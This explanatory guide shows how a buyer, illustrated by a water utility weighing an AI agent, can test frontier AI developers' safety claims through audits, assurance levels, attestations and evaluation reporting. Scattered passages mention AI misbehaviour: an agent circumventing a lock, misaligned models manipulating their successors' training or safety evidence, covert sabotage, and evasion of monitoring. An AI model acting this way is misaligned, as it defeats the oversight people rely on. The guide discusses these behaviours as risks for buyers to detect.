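The review had its own limits. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't do so and made no redactions, but METR wants to remove that power from future reviews. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not apply to.

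A developer can also publish a risk report without an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over the company's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 edition. A buyer should ask for a review of the specific report the vendor cites, since a review of the previous report may be of little use in judging the current one.

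### The four AI Assurance Levels

A buyer can learn from accounting standards how firmly an auditor concluded, but not how much of an AI company the auditor needed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill that gap. At the lowest level the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, and at the highest the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive.

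| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, safeguards on or off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
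| AAL-2, moderate: months | Partial access to the model's internals, test logs, records of release decisions, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, favourable results picked from a larger set, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to all models, training data and any decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
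| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the people who designed the checks |

AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A water utility will mostly care about the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, compares the model it examined with the one in service, and bases its conclusions mainly on direct evidence. For the claim about Model M, an AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no sign of dangerous hacking ability in three weeks, while an AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the score of 11 and confirmed that the developer had followed its release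 rules.

Brundage and colleagues worry that an audit can be accurate about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company as a whole. A developer keeps many models and versions, including internal ones and ones adapted for particular customers. An auditor could truthfully find that the public chatbot is well controlled without examining the version sold to industrial software firms, which has more tools and looser filters. The utility should therefore check which version and configuration an audit report covers, as it should with a vendor's statement.

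Brundage and colleagues admit that their price estimates are very rough guesses. They put AAL-1 at about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the upper levels at several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They did not think the upper two levels were feasible yet.

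Access has improved since then. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed unpublished evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside those companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR was in a stronger position than in its review of Anthropic's R&D claims, though there is no evidence that the work reached AAL-2 at any of the four companies.

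### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under section 10(d) of the act that also requires transparency reports. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety.

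Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer can still choose its auditor and hire a different one next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The clause covers "materials" but doesn't expressly include interviews with staff or access to the model, so an auditor who thinks these are necessary may have to negotiate for them.

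The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them
- the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed

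The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or later.

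The audit covers the developer's compliance with the section. For Model M, the auditor would check whether the developer set thresholds, tested against them and released the model as its framework promised. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements, so the auditor arguably has to consider whether the developer's published claim about the threshold was true. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 20 tasks was a sensible threshold or whether the model is safe to use near a pump. If the developer had set the threshold at 35, it might pass the same audit more easily.

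### The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act bill

A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would go further on this point. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two separate outside checks.

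One is a yearly compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois clause but expressly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The other would apply only to the biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore object to a threshold of 35 even if the developer had followed its framework. This test is also much vaguer than a test of compliance, and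 two competent verifiers could disagree about how to weigh a medical advance against a small chance of disaster.

A verifier would have to report at least every six months, sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time. Its lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the verifier later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplement, which fits the pace of model changes far better than a yearly audit does. However, the supplement would go to the government and the developer, and the bill's publication rule covers only the regular reports, so the utility would need a contract term requiring the vendor to tell it about any supplement.

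The bill would also protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a verifier carelessly approved Model M and an attack then wrecked a treatment plant without hurting anyone, the utility could not recover its losses from the verifier. The protection might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it removes one reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier approved failed the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

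None of this is law. OpenAI supports the audit proposal (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), and in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a September committee session on the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date and said a vote might have to wait until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). As of mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and there is no sign of a vote since. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

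Companies may produce audits before any law requires them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The accord commits participating companies to independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. A buyer whose vendor mentions it should ask who the auditor is, what the auditor has examined so far, and whether there is a report to read.

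### Are outside auditors ready?

The dispute over audits is partly about timing. Few people oppose all outside review of a company's evidence, but many doubt that enough outsiders can do it well yet.

The doubters draw much of their material from the Frontier Model Forum. In August 2025 it wrote that few organisations could conduct rigorous and secure assessments, and that the field had no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum supports outside assessment in what it calls appropriate contexts, as a complement to internal work. Its members have an obvious interest in deciding which contexts are appropriate, but the shortage of capable assessors it describes is real.

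Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that a profession rarely develops until people are required to hire its members. Governments have begun to build an AI auditing profession. Lau and colleagues report that California enacted two laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up state schemes to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification can establish who is qualified, but it cannot by itself create good tests. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly favour audits, fear that rushing to expand them could produce a "checkbox exercise".

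The sceptics have the better argument on standards for now. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for planning work, sampling records and documenting conclusions, but no comparable standard sets how hard a tester must try to make a model hack a network before reporting that it can't. The first Illinois audits will probably show fairly reliably whether a developer kept its promises, but much less reliably whether its tests measured the danger.

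A signed statement is also faster. A developer can sign on the day it releases a model, whereas METR needed two months to review one section of one report. An audit of company practices avoids some of this delay, because release-approval rules and a safety team's habits change more slowly than models. A buyer can then use a recent audit to decide how much weight to give a statement that nobody has yet checked.

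The secrecy argument against audits seems weaker. An auditor who sees test questions or details of a model's design could leak them, and a firm that audits several rivals might pass ideas between them. But the Illinois rules on reading documents at the developer's premises address much of this risk, and METR has worked under comparable limits. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own initiative, METR read the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It found that disclosing them would do Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding, although it thought some of the information in one passage could be released with little harm. The review gives readers who can't see those passages an outsider's assurance that they don't hide a scandal.

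In the same review, private access also let METR learn that one of Anthropic's experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability, which Anthropic itself disclosed. This slightly eased METR's concern about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

The main argument against self-attestation is conflict of interest. A developer that reports a crossed threshold may have to delay a product, spend money on safeguards or lose customers to a rival. Employees who object can be overruled. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Penalties can deter false statements, but only if someone can discover that the statements are false.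 They also do little about sincere judgments that favor the company, such as counting an employee's missing answer as a "no".

Auditors have conflicts of interest too, since the developer usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and, at higher levels, take payment from someone other than the company they audit. A buyer can't arrange any of that, but it can ask who paid and whether the developer could have stopped publication. METR disclosed Anthropic's veto over publication, and a buyer should expect the same openness from any assessor.

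### Matching the check to the stakes

No law or standard specifies which of these checks a buyer should demand. A workable rule is to identify the false claim that would do the most damage and ask for the cheapest check that could plausibly expose it. If nobody can supply that check, the buyer should give the agent less power.

If PumpAssist only summarises data and drafts maintenance orders, on a network with no route to the pumps, a false claim about Model M's hacking ability would probably do limited damage. A signed statement with a version, a date, a result and a threshold is enough, and the utility should spend its effort on keeping the networks apart.

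If the agent proposes settings for an operator to approve, it is closer to the plant and can mislead a tired employee, so the utility should ask for at least one outside check of the same model version, either a test or a review of the risk argument. The model's distance from the threshold also matters. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming a developer's own work may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or above one might also need assessors who use their own methods. A score of 11 against a threshold of 20 leaves some room for error. If version 4.2 scores 18, a modest elicitation failure could hide that the model has crossed the threshold, and the utility should want an independent test before it accepts the upgrade.

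If the vendor wants PumpAssist to change pump settings by itself, neither a signed statement from the developer nor an AAL-1 audit is enough, because an AAL-1 audit takes the developer's word for most things. The utility would need something like an AAL-2 audit of the developer, the lowest level at which an auditor looks for cherry-picked results and confirms that the model in service is the one it examined. It would also need a separate test of the agent with its tools connected. A single utility is unlikely to pay $1 million for an audit, and a small vendor may be unable to persuade the developer to allow one. Until a vendor can produce that evidence, the utility should keep the operator's approval step and not connect the agent directly to the pumps.

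## Statements about how risk was assessed

Whichever check the utility chooses, somebody first has to write a claim precise enough to check. A useful statement about the risk assessment has nine fields. No law or standard sets this list, but Anthropic and OpenAI promise in their frameworks to document most of these items, so a large developer should have the answers on file. The answers below are again for the invented Model M in PumpAssist.

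| Field | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks considered and left out | "We assess all major risks." | "We assessed cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. We did not assess manipulation, or PumpAssist's connection to a plant." |
| Framework version | "We follow our published framework." | "We applied the version of 1 June 2026, which was in force throughout testing and on release day." |
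| Threshold, in words | "Dangerous cyber capability." | "The model can break into a defended company network without a skilled person's help. We take 20 of 40 intrusion tasks as the sign that it can." |
| Finding | "The model is safe." | "Not crossed. The model completed 11 tasks." |
| Safeguards relied on | "Industry-leading protections." | "The finding relies on none. In service, filter version 7 blocks requests for attack code from all PumpAssist customers." |
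| Remaining risk and who accepted it | "Leadership was comfortable." | "Low. The chief safety officer accepted it on 22 September, without relying on a comparison with rival models." |
| Dissent or outside advice | "We consulted leading experts." | "One of six internal reviewers thought our testers had made too little effort. An outside evaluator had the model for ten days and tested cyber only." |
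| Internal use | (blank) | "Our engineers have used the model since 3 August, with access to our training code. We reviewed that use on 31 July." |
| Date and events that void the statement | "Current as of publication." | "True on 25 September 2026. Void if we change the model, loosen filter 7, revise the threshold or have a serious incident. Expires on 25 March 2027." |

Several of the strong answers are less comforting than the weak ones, but they give the utility two facts it can act on. A reviewer had doubts, and nobody assessed the agent's link to the plant.

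### What the assessment covered

The risks an assessment leaves out can matter more to a buyer than the ones it covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability and publishes the results, and it handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. But if a vendor tells the water utility that a Claude model crossed no threshold in the policy, the utility learns nothing about cyberattacks, the danger it cares about most.

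A statement should also make clear which framework it means. OpenAI has two. Its Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks and has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal duties in California and the EU and has three numbered tiers. Microsoft also calls its document the Frontier Governance Framework, so a vendor that cites only that title could mean either company's rules.

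The safeguards field should identify the product as well as the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A finding about what the model can do applies to both products, but a finding that the remaining risk is low because filters block dangerous requests may apply only to Fable.

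### Who accepted the risk, and on whose advice

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the decision. A buyer should ask whether the developer used that argument, because even a very dangerous model can add little to the existing risk.

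In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to justify remaining risk in writing, as the EU code requires. The framework names the companies responsible for compliance, but more detail on who approves a release is in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The utility's form should ask for the name and job title of the person who approves the release.

Developers tend to describe outside testing briefly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, that tested the model before release. METR (2026) describes its own part much more fully. METR worked unpaid, had access for ten business days and used five tasks. It looked only at whether the model was speeding up AI research, and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.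 The statement "METR tested the model before release" would therefore be true, but it would give a buyer no assurance about weapons or hacking.

Internal dissent is harder for buyers to see. Anthropic collects internal criticism of its risk reports and passes it to the people who approve them, but has not promised to publish it. A vendor could at least state how many reviewers disagreed with the finding and on what point, without naming them.

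### Internal use and expiry

Developers can use a model inside the company long before they sell it. This matters to buyers because a misaligned model used inside an AI company might be able to manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy. Vendors' coverage of internal models is incomplete. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models but only the internal models it thinks pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment, which a vendor can cite.

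The last field, on expiry, needs a list of events as well as a date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its filters so that Claude Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the filters still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have added very little risk, but a July statement that relied on the old filters would no longer have described the current product.

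Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes of this kind, but generally in its next risk report, which could be months away. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its report if further training changes a model's abilities, if new uses or connections materially increase the risk, or after a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether the report needs updating for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so a utility that intends to keep using the old model may not get an updated report on it.

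### Three findings that sound alike

A developer that states "the threshold was not crossed" is claiming that the model lacks a certain ability, and needs evidence strong enough to rule out that ability.

"Crossing could not be ruled out" means that the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because the tests had become too easy or their results conflicted. The phrase does not indicate what the developer did next.

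"Treated as crossed as a precaution" describes a decision. The developer applies the stronger safeguards whether or not the model has the ability.

The second and third findings often go together. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under its stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. The second finding is worrying without the third, because the developer can't rule out a danger but carries on as before.

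The most alarming statement, that a developer is treating its model as over the risk threshold, may describe the safest product. If the developer is wrong, customers get some unnecessary filtering. Wrongly declaring a model under the threshold puts dangerous capabilities into service with weaker protection.

Some decisions don't fit any of the three phrases. One is Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research. In the policy log on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published the sabotage report that METR later reviewed, keeping its promise to write one for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. An attestation can record this kind of decision if it has separate boxes for the finding, the developer's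 confidence in it and what the developer did.

### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much a threshold's wording matters. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

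The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Few published thresholds are this specific. Anthropic's footnotes explain both "well-resourced" (for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes) and "otherwise" (for example, with access only to the best AI models of 2023).

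Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's reason is that the model differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The card's summary doesn't explain whether "treat" means that tests had shown the CB-1 ability or that Anthropic assumed it out of caution. An attestation should state which, because a buyer might reasonably want to know.

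In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which experts worked with the model on demanding scientific projects. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

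Mowshowitz agrees with the finding but asks, fairly, what higher number would have met the threshold. An outsider can understand CB-2's description of the ability, but could not have told from the same results whether they met the threshold. A stronger statement would name in advance a result that would change the finding, such as a feasibility score of 6.

The finding also depends on a recent edit to the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for instance by substantially accelerating existing processes. By early 2026 it covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies. Anthropic introduced the test of replacing a specialist on 26 May 2026. In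 its log, Anthropic describes the change as a revision to track the threat better, while ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called it a clarification.

Saving an expert team three weeks looks like decent evidence that a model can speed up experts, but much weaker evidence that it can replace them. Anthropic might well have reached the same finding under the older wording, given the feasibility scores. But the November finding addresses a different question from findings made before May, which limits what a buyer can learn by comparing them.

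### How four frameworks compare

The frameworks of four large developers cover similar dangers but set different thresholds. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft use wording quoted last December in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies. The wording may have changed since, so a buyer should check for later versions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

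| Framework | Risks covered | Who gets dangerous help, at the level closest to CB-1 | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | People with basic technical training | Not stated for CB-1 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks, CBRN, loss of control, manipulation (exploratory) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
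| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a science education | Not stated in the definition |

The baseline, shown in the last column, can change a finding. A model may be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 but only slightly more helpful than a chatbot from 2023, so a developer that measures against the later date will find less added danger. A statement that gives a threshold without its baseline is therefore incomplete.

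OpenAI's cyber tiers are the most directly useful part of these documents for the water utility, because an engineer could ask the vendor which tier applies and get an informative answer. At the top tier, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

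*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

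The companies' weakest areas closely match fields in the attestation. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Only four got any credit for having an executive responsible for risk: Anthropic with 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft with 25% each. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider could never show that they had broken a promise.

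Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field and that scoring involves subjective judgment. They scored companies' documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The scores are most useful for identifying where a vendor's answers are likely to be vague.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for rules it no longer uses, because it rewrote its framework in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added its legal framework on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026).

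### Rules that the signer can rewrite

A developer that attests to following its framework is vouching for compliance with rules it wrote and can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the latter on its own. An Anthropic officer could have truthfully signed "we comply with our Responsible Scaling Policy" in both January and March 2026, but the statement would have covered different commitments each time.

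Smaller edits can matter as much. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. In November Mowshowitz objected to the finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. Anthropic and Mowshowitz could agree on that figure and still disagree about the threshold, because a speed-up compared with a world without AI is no longer enough to cross it.

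Developers have a reasonable case for keeping frameworks revisable, since a fixed framework would preserve the mistakes of its first draft. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. It once finished testing three days late because staff were improving their methods, which broke the rule but probably produced better evidence. It also replaced some placeholder tests with ones it thought were stronger, and acknowledged that this arguably broke the rules too.

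Anthropic's other argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This may be right as public policy, but a buyer needs to know how dangerous a particular product is, not whether a rival's is worse. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

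The case for flexibility is therefore strong for test methods but weaker for thresholds, particularly when a model is close to one. The need for flexibility doesn't justify failing to keep records. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless there is a log of changes and reasons. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of an update.

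An attestation can make use of those logs. It should give the version in force when testing began and on the day of release, any change to a relevant threshold over the previous year, and the developer's reason. It should also give the finding under the old wording. For Model M, the entry might read:

> The developer applied its framework of 1 June 2026. The previous version, of 10 January, set the cyber threshold at 15 tasks. The developer raised the threshold to 20 because it judged five of the tasks too easy to indicate real danger. Model M 4.1 completed 11 tasks, which is below both thresholds.

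If the model had completed 17 tasks, the utility could have seen from the same entry that the model was under the threshold only because the developer had raised the threshold.

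## Statements about evaluation results

The finding about Model M depends on one number, the 11 intrusion tasks it completed. The utility can't learn much from that number until it knows how the developer ran the test. The utility also needs to know what kind of test it was, because a vendor can answer a question about one danger with an accurate result about another.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

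A capability test measures the most a model can do. Testers usually turn the safeguards off, supply good tools and work hard to get a high score, because a determined attacker would do the same. If the score is still low, the developer can claim that the model lacks the ability.

A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model stop people from misusing it. Testers leave those protections on and act as attackers. If version 7 of a filter blocks all their requests for attack code, the vendor can claim that the filter withstood those testers and their methods. The buyer still wouldn't know how well the model could hack if somebody got past the filter.

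A behaviour test measures what a model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave and nobody has asked it to. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contrasts tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave. For PumpAssist, testers might put the agent in a simulated plant, lock it out of a valve it needs for its task, and record whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around the lock.

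Suppose the utility asks whether the agent could act outside its instructions, and the vendor replies that Model M refused 300 harmful requests out of 300. This reply gives a safeguard result and doesn't answer the question, because an agent could refuse every harmful request from a user and still get around the lock to finish a legitimate job. Replying with the score of 11 out of 40 wouldn't answer the question either, although that score gives some idea of how much damage such an agent could do.

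### The ten fields

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the first eight fields below, and McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity. STREAM has no separate item for who ran a test or which results the developer left out. Buyers need both pieces of information because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

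| Field | Entry for Model M | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested, and how it differs from the one sold | "Model M 4.1, the version on sale. PumpAssist 3.2 adds a system prompt, plant tools and filter 7." | The developer may have tested an earlier, weaker version |
| Safeguards | "Off. We used a copy of the model that we trained not to refuse." | A low score may only mean that the model refused |
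| Tools and internet | "A command line and common hacking software. No internet access." | The product may give the model tools that the testers didn't |
| Elicitation effort | "Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts. The model had up to six hours per attempt." | A better-prepared attacker may get far more out of the model |
| Tasks and attempts | "40 tasks, five attempts at each." | One attempt can miss an ability that appears only occasionally |
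| Scoring | "A task counts if any of the five attempts succeeds. A program checks for the stolen file." | An average over all attempts would look lower |
| Baseline | "Version 3.6 completed 6 tasks. Professional security testers averaged 26." | The buyer can't tell whether 11 is a lot |
| Uncertainty | "95% confidence interval: 16% to 43% of tasks of this kind." | A small difference may be luck |
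| Who ran the test | "The developer. An outside evaluator had the model for ten days and ran its own cyber tasks." | The buyer may assume an outsider confirmed the number |
| Results not reported | "We excluded one run after a server fault. Our second cyber test is unfinished." | The developer may have picked its best result |

The confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks the testers included. Model M completed 27.5% of the tasks, and the whole interval is below the threshold of 20 tasks, or 50%. If version 4.2 completed 18 tasks, the interval would run from about 31% to 60%, which includes the threshold. The developer could still truthfully report a score below 20, but the utility couldn't be confident that the model's ability was below the level the threshold represents.

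The elicitation field is probably the hardest to judge from outside. In a hypothetical example in STREAM, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when testers add supporting software, raise its time and length limits, and keep the best of five answers. A developer could honestly report either figure. STREAM therefore calls for developers to report the prompts, tools, limits and sampling method, along with the results of any major variations they tried.

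A "safeguards off" entry in the safeguards field can also mislead, because it doesn't guarantee that the testers saw the model at its strongest. McCaslin and colleagues mention two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 model did better with its safeguards in place than with them removed. Extra training to stop a model refusing may damage its other abilities. Ideally, a developer should report results for both versions.

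When a result comes from an outside evaluator, the buyer should ask how much access the evaluator had and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluators who can only send questions and read answers from those who can also examine some or all of the model's inner workings. Evaluators with deeper access and more time are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Yet UK AISI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If an evaluator has to wait for the commercial product, the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result.

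Publishing some entries would help an attacker or a competitor. Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about them in its report. The utility can accept the same arrangement. It should also copy STREAM's rule that everything must be in one document, so that its staff don't have to search someone else's research paper for a human baseline.

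STREAM only measures how well tests are reported, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. But complete entries give the utility's adviser enough information to notice a poor test.

### How system cards have measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, assessed each test in them, and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

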